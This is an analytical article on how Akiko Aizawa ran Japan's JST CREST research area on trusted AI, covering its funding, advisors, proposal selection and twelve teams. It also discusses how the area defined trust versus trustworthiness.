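# Akiko Aizawa and the management of Japan's CREST research area on trusted AI

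## The research area, its supervisor and its advisors

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) opened Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems, a publicly funded research area, in 2020. Its twelve teams work on subjects as varied as deepfake detection, surgical robots, music recommendation and the statistics of cause and effect. Their common task is to develop AI that people can use widely in society and feel safe using. Akiko Aizawa, a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), supervises the area with the help of twelve advisors. In the area's self-assessment for its mid-term evaluation, JST's *「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2025), Aizawa puts the teams' combined research budget at ¥3,729 million, including planned spending.

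### JST, CREST and the strategic objective

JST is a national agency that funds research at universities, public institutes and companies. The area belongs to CREST, JST's programme for team research. Each CREST research area has a theme, a budget, advisors and a supervisor who runs a portfolio of teams. JST started CREST in 1995, after Japan's asset bubble collapsed, when the government hoped to rebuild the economy through advanced technology and saw an urgent need for better conditions in basic research. This history comes from JST's *第4回戦略的創造研究推進事業国際レビュー 評価用資料* (2020), a briefing for an international review of the agency's strategic basic research. That research, which includes CREST, costs a little over ¥40 billion a year.

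Another part is PRESTO, which supports individual researchers. JST's *戦略的創造研究推進事業における２０２０年度新規研究領域と研究総括の決定および研究提案の募集（第２期）について* (2020), the press release that announced Aizawa's area, lists funding of ¥150–500 million over at most five and a half years for each CREST team and ¥30–40 million over at most three and a half years for each PRESTO researcher.

The science ministry, MEXT, decides what a new research area is for by setting a strategic objective, and JST then designs research areas to serve it. To find its objectives, the ministry collects publication statistics and reports on research trends, interviews researchers, and holds workshops with people from science, industry and the humanities. In *CREST「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」研究総括説明*, Aizawa (2021) told prospective applicants that "Trusted AI" was one of five objectives for fiscal 2020.

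The objective goes back to March 2019, when a government council adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The principles are based on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The seven principles cover human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness with accountability and transparency. In June 2019 the same council adopted a national AI strategy that called for "Trusted Quality AI". According to the Cabinet Office's *研究開発工程表について*, this became one of four core fields of AI research in the government's plans, alongside basic theory, hardware and system components.

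Three months before JST announced the area, Toshikazu Fukushima (2020), in *人間中心社会に向けたAI研究開発の潮流*, told journalists that principles of this kind do not specify what an engineer should build. Fukushima, a fellow at JST's policy think tank, the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), listed six problems that called for technical work. Deep learning gives no reasons that a person can follow, and it reproduces the biases in its training data. Small changes to an input can also fool it. For example, slight markings on a stop sign led one system to read it as a speed limit. Engineers cannot test it in the usual way, because nobody has written down the correct behaviour to test against, and a single added training example may change how the whole system behaves. Volvo's detector for large animals, for instance, recognised deer but missed kangaroos. The remaining two problems were forged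 video and the manipulation of opinion through social media. Fukushima also argued that safe, high-quality AI could become a competitive strength for Japan.

The ministry's own English text, MEXT's *Trusted AI*, has three goals:

1. new techniques that overcome the limits of current AI;
2. techniques that make AI systems reliable and safe;
3. techniques that make data reliable and that support decision-making and consensus-building.

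These goals closely match Fukushima's briefing. Opacity, bias, fragility and the testing problem fall under the second goal, and forgery and manipulation fall under the third. The first goal corresponds to the end of the briefing, which covers a next generation of AI that would combine deep learning with explicit knowledge and symbolic reasoning. The ministry consults CRDS, among other sources, when it sets objectives, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence. The goals are also so broad that a designer of low-energy chips and a builder of online forums for public debate could both claim to serve them, and both now lead teams in the area.

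JST opened a sister area in PRESTO under the same objective, with Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University as supervisor. According to JST's *The Fundamental Technologies for Trustworthy AI*, that area emphasises new theory and restating the problems of current AI from fresh angles before trying to solve them. Both areas belong to the AIP Network Lab, JST's group of AI-related research areas, which numbered fifteen in 2020. The lab and a research centre at RIKEN, a national research institute, are the two halves of a ministry project that began in fiscal 2016. In practice, the lab is a way to manage research areas jointly. It has organised calls with German and French funding agencies, and it runs the AIP Challenge, which gives young members of CREST teams, including graduate students, grants to pursue their own topics. They present their results to supervisors and advisors from other areas.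 JST (2022) pointed out this benefit to applicants in the area's last call.

### What the supervisor may decide

JST compares a supervisor to the director of a "network-type institute", a temporary institute whose laboratories stay in their own universities. Under JST's 2020 announcement, the supervisor sets the policy for running the area and selects the projects. The supervisor also adjusts and approves each team's research plan, including its budget and membership, calls the meetings at which teams report progress, visits laboratories, gives advice, and evaluates the projects.

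These powers over the teams are wide, but they apply only within the area, and the supervisor has no control over the objective. A board of research directors oversees the whole scheme and divides the money among areas. When a team in Aizawa's area needs more than its allotment, Aizawa ranks the request against others and submits it to a budget review that CREST holds about three times a year.

In its 2020 briefing, JST listed a known weakness in how areas were evaluated. Evaluators judged how an area was managed and how far it had progressed towards its objective, but nobody judged whether the objective or the area had been a sensible choice, and evaluators had no channel for sending recommendations back to the ministry. Aizawa addressed that choice in 2025, under a separate heading, and judged the area's aims sound. The outside evaluators' report, JST's *CREST｢信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術｣研究領域中間評価報告書*,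 has no matching heading. It calls the area's approach very worthwhile, but its assessment is organised under management and progress, so it is better evidence about how Aizawa ran the area than about whether Japan needed it.

JST surveys possible areas and people to lead them, and the board of research directors discusses the findings and evaluates the candidates before JST appoints a supervisor. JST announced Aizawa's appointment on 14 April 2020, when Aizawa was a professor in NII's Digital Content and Media Sciences Research Division and an aide to the institute's director. In the JST self-assessment, Aizawa does not give the reasons for the choice and refers readers to the evaluation of new areas that the agency published for that year. JST's *信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術* (2021), an entry in the agency's project database, still listed Aizawa as supervisor when JST last updated it in March 2026.

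### The advisors

The advisors take part in every stage of the work, from selection to running the area to evaluation. Aizawa writes that the panel balances fields of expertise with careers in industry, government and academia. Ten members come from technical fields, and the other two, Masaki Fukuda and Yuko Murakami, cover law and ethics.

| Advisor | Expertise | Institution on appointment |
|---|---|---|
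| Hiroyuki Okada | Cognitive developmental robotics | Tamagawa University |
| Manabu Okumura | Natural language processing | Tokyo Institute of Technology |
| Toshihiro Kamishima | Machine learning, data mining | National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology |
| Yoichi Sato | Computer vision | University of Tokyo |
| Yukari Tsuji | Telecommunications | NTT Advanced Technology |
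| Kenji Fukumizu | Intelligent informatics, statistics | Institute of Statistical Mathematics |
| Shiho Moriai | Cryptography, security | National Institute of Information and Communications Technology |
| Makoto Yokoo | Multi-agent systems | Kyushu University |
| Naoki Wakamiya | Bio-inspired information engineering | Osaka University |
| Hironori Washizaki | Software and information systems, programming education | Waseda University |
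| Masaki Fukuda | Communications law and policy; ethical, legal and social issues | Osaka University |
| Yuko Murakami | Philosophy of information | Rikkyo University |

The twelve panel members named on Aizawa's slides of March 2021 are the same twelve that JST listed in March 2026 on the area's web page, *Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems*, though several of the advisors changed posts in between.

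The outside evaluators called the selection of advisors balanced, but suggested that the area also arrange advice from experts in AI quality assurance, the ethics of AI research and development, and causal inference. They thought sociologists, policy practitioners and company researchers would be useful too. Their wording was mild, and they asked for chances to hear from such people, which need not mean seats on the panel.

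The area already had some of this expertise. Washizaki is a software engineer, and quality assurance is part of software engineering. But Fukushima argued in 2020 that the established methods of software engineering fail on systems that learn from examples, so a general background in the subject only partly answers the evaluators. Fuyuki Ishikawa, an advisor to the sister PRESTO area, is a closer specialist and leads a JST project on engineering methods for AI. In March 2023, NII announced a technique from Ishikawa's group for lowering the risk from errors in image recognition (NII, 2023). Such errors are difficult to repair because fixing one can cause new ones elsewhere.

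Before the evaluation, Aizawa had also held a special session with Fukushima's help, open to PRESTO researchers, at which outside experts explained current AI governance policy and guidelines for AI quality. The evaluators recommended this kind of event, and the session covered two of the subjects on their list. However, a single session does not give a team the yearly reading of its plan that an advisor provides.

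The gap in ethics looks small. Murakami is a philosopher and Fukuda works at a research centre for ethical, legal and social issues, although the evaluators may have meant something narrower, the conduct of AI research itself. The evaluators also asked for company researchers. The panel already had one, Tsuji, who came from an NTT subsidiary and has since become a senior vice president for research and development at NTT. Tsuji is the only advisor from a company, while Arimura's fifteen advisors include one from NEC and one from Kao. No advisor on Aizawa's panel is a sociologist.

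The criticism applies most strongly to causal inference. One of the twelve teams, under Shohei Shimizu of Shiga University, develops methods for working out from data what causes what, and applies them to public policy, environmental science and medicine. The advisor with the closest listed field is Fukumizu, a statistician. Shimizu's team has the expertise, but it cannot be the independent critic of its own plan. Aizawa's claim that every project has an advisor close to its topic therefore holds only if "close" is read loosely. The claim is even weaker for medicine, which the evaluators did not raise. At least four teams test their methods on surgery, diagnosis or health data, and none of the twelve advisors has medicine as a listed field.

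### The timetable

JST gave each cohort, meaning the teams chosen in one call, about five and a half years. The first cohort's term ran from October 2020 to March 2026, although JST announced the teams only on 24 November 2020, in *戦略的創造研究推進事業における２０２０年度第２期新規研究課題の決定について* (2020). The second cohort began in October 2021 and runs until March 2027. The third began in October 2022 and will finish in March 2028, at the end of Japan's fiscal year 2027, when the research area also closes.

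These dates limited how much the teams could use the evaluators' advice. Aizawa submitted the self-assessment in February 2025, when the five teams of the first cohort had about thirteen months left. Shimizu's team, in the third cohort, had three years left, so at least the suggestion about causal inference came in time to be useful. Aizawa and the advisors had chosen all twelve projects before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Aizawa writes that when the area began, nobody had foreseen how fast the field would change.

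## How proposals were invited and chosen

JST received 128 proposals in the area's three calls and chose twelve. Aizawa set out the selection policy in the calls and explained it to prospective applicants in briefings, including ones in March 2021 and April 2022. In the later self-assessment for JST, Aizawa names three priorities: clear milestones, a clear definition of trusted AI, and members from outside computer science where the research needed them.

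### What applicants had to show

In the 2021 briefing for JST, Aizawa concluded that the area was open to work on many real-world information systems. This followed from the meaning of "AI system", which Aizawa took from the government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. Those principles apply to advanced, complex information systems in general, on the premise that nearly all of them contain AI or technology that raises the same problems.

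A year later, in the April 2022 slides for JST, Aizawa warned applicants that although most computing research was in scope, good research alone was not enough. She asked them to consider what requirements a "trusted" system should meet, how anyone could evaluate it, and whether many people would accept the answer.

In both briefings, Aizawa told applicants to cover these points in the summary on the first page:

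1. the definition of reliability they had in mind, and how they would evaluate it;
2. the impact of the results, meaning who would use them and how;
3. why theirs was the best team for the work.

The panel had already marked proposals down for this before the 2022 warning. In comments on the 2021 round, which JST published with those of other supervisors, Aizawa wrote that some technically strong proposals had not scored well because their accounts of reliability, of its link to the research, or of the plan and methods fell short.

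Proposals also had to meet all the criteria that CREST applies in every area. The research had to serve the strategic objective, fit the area, and be original basic work of international standing. The leader needed a track record and some early sign that the idea would work, and could include only collaborators who were indispensable to it. Aizawa welcomed both first-time applicants and researchers who had finished earlier CREST or PRESTO projects, but cautioned the second group that continuing their old work would not be enough.

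The calls listed nine example themes and allowed others. A team could take on one or more themes, and had to set an ambitious target and work backwards from it to the research it needed. Aizawa wanted whole AI systems that people could trust, as well as better components, so she advised applicants to consider members from ethics, law and philosophy. In the Japanese text of the 2021 call, JST also suggests people from the industries that would use the systems, but the English version omits this.

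### Milestones in place of a stage gate

Aizawa spread each team's budget over five years without a stage gate (a review that decides whether a team's funding continues), because stable projects mattered and teams were likely to have trouble hiring staff. In return, applicants had to commit to clear milestones up to their team's mid-term evaluation. In the 2022 call, JST asked for a goal for the end of the project and milestones for the three-year mark, both as specific as possible.

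An earlier CREST area on AI, which began in fiscal 2016 under Minoru Eto of Osaka University, did have a stage gate. In his final report for JST, Eto describes a first phase of about two and a half years, with up to ¥75 million per team. Teams that passed the gate could receive up to ¥300 million over three more years. Eto's panel chose 18 of 140 proposals. Eleven teams went on to the second phase, and two of them had each absorbed another team.

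Eto does not regard the gate as a failure. Because the first commitment was small, the panel could take risks, and it accepted some proposals that three or more reviewers had voted against. It could also back compact projects led by associate professors. But teams found it hard to employ research staff on such short funding, and Eto concluded that the gate did not suit how universities hire and budget. Eto suggested that teams that miss the larger award stay in CREST at their original size.

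Aizawa's design avoids the hiring problem, but it probably made the panel more cautious, since a panel that commits up to ¥300 million at the outset has more reason to prefer an established professor. Only two of the twelve leaders in her area, Shinya Takamaeda and Mahito Sugiyama, were associate professors when selected, compared with seven of Eto's 18, although the calls encouraged ambitious proposals from younger researchers. The comparison is rough because the two areas may have attracted different applicants. Milestones are also a weaker control than a gate. If a team misses one, the evaluators have something definite to criticise, but the funding does not stop automatically.

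### The three rounds

The panel read the proposals and then interviewed a short list. Aizawa gives these figures in the self-assessment, and the success rates are calculated from them.

| Year | Applications | Interviewed | Chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 41 | 12 | 5 | 12% |
| 2021 | 49 | 10 | 4 | 8% |
| 2022 | 38 | 9 | 3 | 8% |
| Total | 128 | 31 | 12 | 9% |

The panel rejected three-quarters of the applicants on the written proposal alone, which made the first page important. It selected about two in five of those it interviewed. The last call drew the fewest applications, but applicants were no more likely to succeed because the panel also chose fewer teams.

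Aizawa wrote in the 2021 comments that the panel had turned down some highly rated proposals because it could select only a limited number. She invited unsuccessful applicants to revise their plans and try again in the final round.

JST published the same figures for twelve other CREST areas that year. Together, the thirteen areas accepted 66 of 651 proposals, or about 10%, so Aizawa's area was only slightly more selective than average. It was much more selective than two other areas in the AIP Network Lab. The area on secure software accepted five of 26 proposals, and the one on mathematics and information science accepted five of 24. Trusted AI received about twice as many proposals as either of them and accepted one fewer.

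### The Japanese-French proposals

In 2021 and 2022, JST also accepted joint proposals from Japanese and French groups, under an arrangement with France's National Research Agency (ANR). The two group leaders wrote one proposal in English and submitted it to both agencies. Each agency reviewed it, and then the agencies decided together. The Japanese panel judged joint proposals alongside the ordinary ones and gave neither kind an advantage. The Japanese group could ask for as much money as any other CREST team, whatever the size of the French budget.

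Submitting a joint proposal was somewhat risky, because a Japanese leader who did so could not also submit an ordinary one. The text also had to be final by the French deadline, which came first. In 2021 ANR closed its call on 6 May, less than six weeks after Aizawa's briefing and twelve days before JST's deadline.

The panel received eight joint proposals, three in 2021 and five in 2022, and chose none. Aizawa calls this unfortunate and gives no reasons. Success rates were about 8% in both years, so eight ordinary proposals would have had roughly an even chance of all failing, and the result doesn't necessarily mean that the joint proposals were weak or that the panel disliked them. Elsewhere in CREST in 2021, the area on mathematics and information science accepted one of its two joint proposals, while an area on the mechanical properties of materials accepted none of six.

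Aizawa attributed the rise in applications in 2021 partly to the French arrangement. The arrangement explains less than half of the increase, since ordinary proposals also rose, from 41 to 46.

### The twelve teams

The budgets below are Aizawa's figures as of November 2024, in millions of yen.

| Cohort | Leader | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Takayuki Ito | Online platform where software agents help people debate and agree | 387 |
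| 2020 | Kentaro Inui | AI that explains its judgements in language | 304 |
| 2020 | Isao Echizen | Detecting and countering AI-generated fake media | 321 |
| 2020 | Masataka Goto | Recommender systems, mainly for music, whose behaviour users can explore | 307 |
| 2020 | Kensaku Mori | Medical AI and robots that show doctors where the AI is unsure | 302 |
| 2021 | Hisashi Kashima | Problem-solving by AI together with many people | 288 |
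| 2021 | Shinya Takamaeda | Energy-efficient machine learning spread across many devices | 310 |
| 2021 | Ichiro Takeuchi | Statistical tests for hypotheses generated by AI, with medical uses | 307 |
| 2021 | Seiji Yamada | Helping people trust an AI neither too much nor too little | 308 |
| 2022 | Atsushi Shimada | Analysis of educational data to support teaching and learning | 298 |
| 2022 | Shohei Shimizu | Working out cause and effect from data | 296 |
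| 2022 | Mahito Sugiyama | Machine learning connected to symbolic reasoning | 298 |

The calls set a ceiling of ¥300 million per team before indirect costs. Eight teams' budgets exceed it because they include increases made after selection. The listed budgets add up to ¥3,726 million, ¥3 million less than JST's printed total, a difference that rounding can explain. Apart from Ito's, the budgets are nearly equal. Takamaeda's team, which designs computer chips, has only ¥12 million more than Sugiyama's, whose core work is mathematical.

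Three of the leaders, one in each cohort, work at Aizawa's institute, NII. They are Echizen, Yamada and Sugiyama, and Yamada is also in Aizawa's research division. NII is a national centre for computing research, so it is not surprising that some winners work there. But Aizawa does not explain in the self-assessment how the panel handled possible conflicts of interest, and the outside evaluators do not raise the matter.

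The teams varied in how far they reached beyond computer science. JST's *Trusted quality AI systems* lists the main collaborators for the 2020, 2021 and 2022 cohorts on separate pages. In the 2020 cohort, Ito's collaborators include Susumu Ohnuma, a professor of humanities, and Goto's include Shinichi Furuya of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. In the 2021 cohort, Takeuchi has two collaborators from medical schools, while all of Kashima's work in computing or data science. Shimizu's collaborators in the 2022 cohort include an environmental researcher, a professor of medicine and a researcher at a company, SUSMED. None of the main collaborators listed belongs to a law faculty, although law was one of the fields Aizawa had recommended. Teams may have legal experts in less senior roles.

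### How the teams fit the call

In the self-assessment, Aizawa matched the teams to the nine example themes, which come under the ministry's three goals.

| Goal | Example theme in the call | Teams matched in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New AI techniques | Combining deep learning with reasoning from knowledge and language | Inui, Sugiyama |
| New AI techniques | Learning from the real world without masses of labelled data | Shimizu |
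| New AI techniques | Principles drawn from the brain and human cognition | Goto, Inui, Yamada |
| Reliable, safe systems | Explainability: systems that can give grounds for their decisions | Inui, Mori, Takeuchi, Yamada, Sugiyama, Shimada and others |
| Reliable, safe systems | Expanding data, removing its biases or making it anonymous | Echizen |
| Reliable, safe systems | Robustness to unexpected cases and changing conditions | Mori, Takamaeda |
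| Reliable, safe systems | Safety and quality assurance for whole systems | Kashima, Takamaeda, Shimada |
| Reliable data and human decisions | Detecting and dealing with fakes | Echizen |
| Reliable data and human decisions | Helping people decide or reach agreement | Ito, Goto, Yamada |

From the second call onwards, Aizawa told applicants that the panel would consider the balance of themes across the area and the mix of theory and practical implementation. The briefings included a map of the teams already chosen, so applicants could see where the gaps were. The later selections fit this policy. According to Aizawa's matching of teams to themes, the first cohort had no team working on quality assurance or on learning without large amounts of labelled data. Kashima and Takamaeda filled the first gap in 2021, and Shimizu filled the second in 2022.

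However, Aizawa did the matching after the fact, and some of the matches are loose. Shimizu's team infers causes from data such as the health records of about 400,000 people a year, which is quite different from building an AI that learns by interacting with the world. Quality assurance also gets less attention than its three matched teams suggest. Fukushima's view that established software engineering is not enough for AI also appears in the calls, but none of the three teams has a general new method for it as its main subject. Kashima studies cooperation between people and AI, Takamaeda distributed learning, and Shimada education. Takeuchi's statistical tests arguably come closer, but Aizawa lists them under explainability.

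### Balance and its price

The outside evaluators told JST that the selection was well balanced. They relied on a grouping of the teams under four headings that Aizawa drew up later and that does not appear in the 2021 and 2022 calls. The dates when teams filled the gaps in the original themes are better evidence that the panel planned for balance.

Choosing a broad range of projects suited the area's wide objective and gave some protection against surprises. Eto's area received no proposals for basic research on language processing, which Eto later regretted when large language models transformed the field. Aizawa's panel had chosen Inui's language team in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and the team was able to shift to studying how such models work internally.

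The drawback is that the teams have little in common. Only one team works on fake media and only one on causal inference, so the area has no rival approach to compare with theirs and no replacement if their work fails. A method for testing medical hypotheses is of no obvious use to a team building a music service. In November 2023 some of the area's advisors said that links between teams were missing in places. The outside evaluators also thought cooperation within the area might be insufficient, though they noted that the area had started during the pandemic.

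A narrower call, such as one limited to explainability and quality assurance, would have made it easier for teams to cooperate and allowed them to compare methods directly. It would also have excluded Ito's and Echizen's teams, whose work the evaluators later singled out for praise. The wider call was reasonable because the ministry wanted progress on all three goals, but it left Aizawa to connect the teams after they were selected.

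## What "trusted AI" was taken to mean

Aizawa required applicants to define *shinraisei*, which can mean "reliability" or "trustworthiness", on the first page of their proposals. JST translated it as "reliability" in the English calls. In the 2025 self-assessment for JST, Aizawa glosses it as "trustworthiness" and uses "reliability" for quality assurance, although the same word also appears there in the ministry's goal of making AI reliable and safe. An applicant could therefore have answered in good faith with a target for accuracy. By November 2023, some advisors were complaining that teams had not shown what they meant by trusted AI.

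### Reliability, trustworthiness and trust

A system is reliable if it meets its quality requirements. For example, if a hospital requires software to find 95 of every 100 tumours in X-rays, software that does so in testing is reliable. Trustworthiness is wider and covers all the qualities that give people grounds for trusting the software, as far as objective evidence backs them, such as whether it works equally well for men and women and how it protects patients' records. Trust is a doctor's own judgement that the software is dependable. The doctor may reach it by studying the evidence, or because a colleague likes the product.

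Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) explains the difference with a mortgage. The bank is the "trustor", the party that trusts, and the borrower is the "trustee", the party it trusts. The bank cannot observe future repayments, so it looks for features of the borrower that make repayment likely. IPA counts a feature as trustworthiness only if the trustor can verify it.

The confusion between "reliability" and "trustworthiness" predates the research area. According to CRDS's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 システム・情報科学技術分野（2023年）* (2023), engineers in the 1980s and 1990s concentrated on the reliability of hardware and basic software. In the 2000s they added applications and safety, and used the term "dependability". With AI they began to discuss trustworthiness, which adds resilience, privacy and security. Kambashi, in *ITサービスにおける Trustworthiness*, translates both "reliability" and "trustworthiness"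 as *shinraisei*, adds the English word in brackets to distinguish them, and notes that people still confuse the two.

The difference affects what engineers have to check. In a 2026 survey for JST, CRDS compares the international standard for software quality with a list of traits for trustworthy AI from NIST, the US standards agency. The software standard has eight characteristics, including security, usability and reliability in a narrower sense than the one used here. NIST's list adds traits such as fairness, privacy, explainability and accountability, which a team working only from the software standard could miss.

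### Aizawa's scheme of harms

Aizawa first approached trusted AI by considering what can go wrong. In the 2021 briefing slides for JST, she sorted harms by how aware people are of causing them. Some are intentional, such as spreading fakes. Others are unintended, as when a system receives an input its designers did not expect. A third kind is unconscious and comes from the limits of human ability, such as cognitive and social bias. She matched these harms with three technical tasks: defending against attacks, supporting people's work, and overcoming the limits of human cognition.

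The scheme helped Aizawa plan the portfolio. She used it with the ministry's three goals to map the five teams of the first cohort. But a team cannot tell from a list of harms when it has succeeded, and a system can avoid every harm on the list and still go unused because nobody trusts it.

In the 2022 slides for JST, Aizawa kept the scheme but redrew the map to run from work centred on AI systems to work centred on people. She also borrowed a scale of human involvement from a review by Davinder Kaur and colleagues. At one end, people check every AI decision before acting on it. Further along, they can override decisions, or they watch the system and step in if something goes wrong. At the far end, they take part only in designing the system. The further along the scale a system is, the more its users have to trust it.

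### The discussions of 2024

In October 2023, Aizawa and the advisors evaluated the first-cohort teams at mid-term. The results published by JST are favourable, but the panel told two teams to connect their work more clearly to the area's subject. Ito's team had to clarify what "better" agreement meant in terms of *shinraisei* and how to assess it objectively. Mori's team had to work out how showing an AI's uncertainty would contribute to trust in it, and how to measure that contribution.

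The advisors made their complaints the following month in a questionnaire, which Aizawa summarises in the self-assessment for JST. They also asked the area's leadership to tell the teams what "our" trusted AI was, as a final goal. Aizawa instead asked the teams to discuss their definitions together. At two meetings in 2024, team leaders and advisors split into four mixed groups and then presented their conclusions.

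In the first session, some teams spoke only about the performance an AI should have, without separating the AI from the person who trusts it, and the participants talked past one another. To clear this up, Aizawa adopted a model from Fukushima of CRDS in which the person is the trustor and the AI is the trustee. Trustworthiness belongs to the AI and trust belongs to the person, so either can exist without the other. Aizawa reports that many teams found the model easy to understand and accepted it.

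*SoK:デジタル社会におけるトラスト形成の課題と展望* (Fukushima, 2024) models trust from an information-processing standpoint and uses the model to relate research in different fields. Its keywords include *shinrai sōtōsei*, a term for trustworthiness that avoids the double meaning of *shinraisei*. Outside Japan, Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues also make the distinction in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, where they separate a system's intrinsic trustworthiness from the trustworthiness people perceive in it.

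A model of trust with only two parties leaves out whoever carries the evidence between them. Yasushi Matsumoto, an adviser to another programme on trust, gives medicine as an example in his April 2025 slides for JST. A state qualification, a certificate that proves it and a system of hospital permits support a patient's trust in a doctor. Most AI users are in the patient's position because they cannot examine test data themselves. Matsumoto also suspects that Japanese translations often blur the distinction between trust and trustworthiness.

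Aizawa then sorted the teams into four groups of three.

| Group | Purpose | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Solving social problems | Use trusted AI to tackle problems in society | Echizen, Ito, Kashima |
| Cooperation between people and AI | Go beyond the limits of human ability by working with AI | Goto, Mori, Yamada |
| Explaining principles | Find out how AI works, or create new kinds of model | Inui, Shimizu, Sugiyama |
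| Building infrastructure | Build AI foundations for a wide range of problems | Shimada, Takamaeda, Takeuchi |

The teams are grouped by purpose, which only partly meets the advisors' request for a common definition. Within the infrastructure group, Takeuchi wants to guarantee that an AI's discoveries are sound, while Shimada wants educational analysis that is immediate, persuasive and adaptable. Aizawa accepts this variety, writing that the requirements depend on the application. The teams in the cooperation group come closest to a shared view of trust. They assume that AI will sometimes be wrong and study how people can work with it anyway.

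### Four teams as test cases

Takamaeda's team develops federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and sends only changes to the model to a central computer. The data never leave the device. For such systems, the team defines "trust" by four requirements, which Aizawa sets out in the self-assessment for JST:

1. The system protects the privacy of data and models as its users and designers intend.
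2. Its legitimate users benefit from it fairly.
3. It adapts automatically to changing conditions, so people can use it without worry.
4. It uses little energy and places a small burden on the environment.

This definition goes well beyond accuracy by including privacy and fairness, and engineers can measure much of it. But under Fukushima's model it defines trustworthiness rather than trust, since nearly everything in it describes the machine. A system could meet all four requirements and still leave its users suspicious. Low energy use is also an odd reason to trust a system, because a system that uses little energy can still be wrong. A more serious problem is that the definition omits resistance to sabotage, even though the team has studied "backdoor" attacks on federated learning, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

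Takeuchi's team looks for evidence about individual results, especially when an AI picks a hypothesis from the same data that researchers then use to test it. Suppose an AI compares brain scans of patients and healthy people in 20 regions, where the only differences are independent random noise. The AI reports the most striking region, and a researcher tests it at the usual 5% level, as though they had chosen it in advance. Any one region would pass by chance 5% of the time, but the most striking region passes whenever at least one of the 20 would. The chance that none passes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the researcher announces a false finding about 64% of the time.

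Selective inference corrects for the AI's choice of region. The researcher calculates how often noise would produce so strong a result, counting only the cases in which the AI would have picked this region. If the region has an ordinary p-value of 3%, noise alone would make a region chosen in advance look this striking 3% of the time. But the most striking of 20 noise-only regions reaches this level about 46% of the time, so the result is unremarkable. The correction brings the rate of false findings back to 5%.

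Statisticians first developed the method for use when choosing variables in linear models. It is harder to apply to a deep network, because researchers have to work out which other data would have led the network to the same choice. Takeuchi explains in the team's 2024 annual report for JST that each network design used to require new mathematics and software. The team has now automated this work for networks whose calculations break down into linear pieces, including most of the convolutional networks used on images. Users load a trained model in ONNX, a common file format, and get corrected p-values without further programming. The team has also built its methods into a system for viewing pathology slides and is preparing a trial with Kurume University Hospital.

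Of the four teams, Takeuchi's offers the clearest case of trustworthiness because it attaches objective evidence to a particular output. But a significance test does not show whether all the slides came from one unusual hospital, or whether a real difference is too small to matter to a patient. A pathologist may also misread the p-value and trust the finding too much.

Yamada's team works on that last problem, aiming to calibrate trust so that people rely on an AI as much as its performance justifies. Suppose an AI reads clear X-rays correctly 90% of the time and blurred ones 60% of the time, while a doctor is right 75% of the time on both. A doctor who always follows the AI over-trusts it on the blurred images, and one who always ignores it under-trusts it on the clear ones.

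In the 2024 annual report for JST, Yamada describes a statistical model that predicts over- and under-trust, and "calibration cues" that prompt people to adjust their trust. One version uses mixed reality, which places computer images in the user's surroundings, and the team found it effective in experiments. The team also built a prototype workstation for lung-cancer screening and ran experiments with doctors, though Yamada gives no results for these.

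In the X-ray example, a cue helps the doctor only if the system can tell which images the AI is likely to misread. If that estimate is wrong, the cue will mislead the doctor. Yamada's approach to calibration therefore depends on good evidence about the AI.

Goto's team lets users gather some of the evidence themselves. In the 2023 evaluation for JST, Aizawa and the advisors note that the team identified three problems with recommender systems: they can steer people, people can trust them too much, and people can become confined to what they suggest. The team's answer is "explorability", which means users can change how the recommender behaves and see how its suggestions change. In July 2023 the team and a company opened Kiite World, a music service that also displays the recommender's internal state.

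The panel described explorability as a complement to explainability. An explainable recommender might show a listener that it chose a song for its piano part. With an explorable one, the listener could turn down the preference for piano and hear whether the suggestions changed. The listener can check the explanation this way, but only with the settings that the designers provide, so an operator could still influence the suggestions in hidden ways. Music is also an easy test, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes. A surgeon could not try out settings on a patient, except perhaps in a simulation.

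### Whether better quality is enough

In the self-assessment for JST, Aizawa writes that teams which had aimed only at quality assurance were beginning to put trustworthiness at the centre of their goals, and she credits the group discussions and the advisors' comments. In their report for JST, the outside evaluators agreed that the area had pushed hard for a shared understanding. But in a few places they still saw a belief that AI becomes trustworthy once people have more confidence in its quality, and they asked for continued leadership on this. The two accounts are compatible, since Aizawa claims only that the change is under way.

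Aizawa also partly defends the importance of quality. She considers trust in an AI very different from its performance, but thinks the two are closely connected in systems that serve as social infrastructure, where performance can be the main source of trust. One example is the Takamaeda team's system for monitoring landslides from satellite data. People who live below a slope will judge it by whether warnings come in time and how many are false, since they will probably never operate the system or read an explanation of its output.

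Even there, people have to learn that the system performs well. In slides for JST, Matsumoto warns that a system's trustworthiness is not always apparent to the person deciding whether to trust it. People may also avoid the evidence. In online experiments by Inui's team, more people than expected avoided fact-check articles that contradicted misinformation they believed, though these experiments concerned news and are only indirect evidence about trust in AI. High quality can also lead to over-trust. After ten years of accurate warnings, residents might rely on the monitor for a slope it does not cover.

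The evaluators were therefore right that quality alone is not enough, even if Aizawa is right about where trust in infrastructure mostly comes from. They also advised the area to state, when it publishes its results, what it means by trust, the conditions under which a technique works, how much the technique can guarantee, and what users should watch out for. For a landslide monitor, this would mean naming the slopes and weather conditions it can handle.

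### Trust without a full explanation

Near the end of the self-assessment for JST, Aizawa argues that an AI's reliability does not necessarily depend on people being able to explain its results fully. Until now, she writes, science has treated a model's predictions as reliable because people could explain the grounds for them. AI has brought into wide use models that preserve the complexity of what they describe, and people accept these models even though they can interpret them only to some extent and find them difficult to explain. Aizawa concludes that people will have to redraw the boundary between understanding something and trusting it.

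The argument's weak step is inferring reliability from acceptance. Under the distinction the area adopted in 2024, wide acceptance shows that people trust these models, but not that the models are trustworthy. The argument also needs the premise that other evidence can take the place of an explanation.

That premise is plausible. Because doctors could observe aspirin's effects, they used it for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. This supports Aizawa's conclusion, though it also suggests that science was never as strict about explanation as she implies. Takeuchi's tests are another possible substitute, since they can show that a finding is unlikely to be noise, even though they don't explain it.

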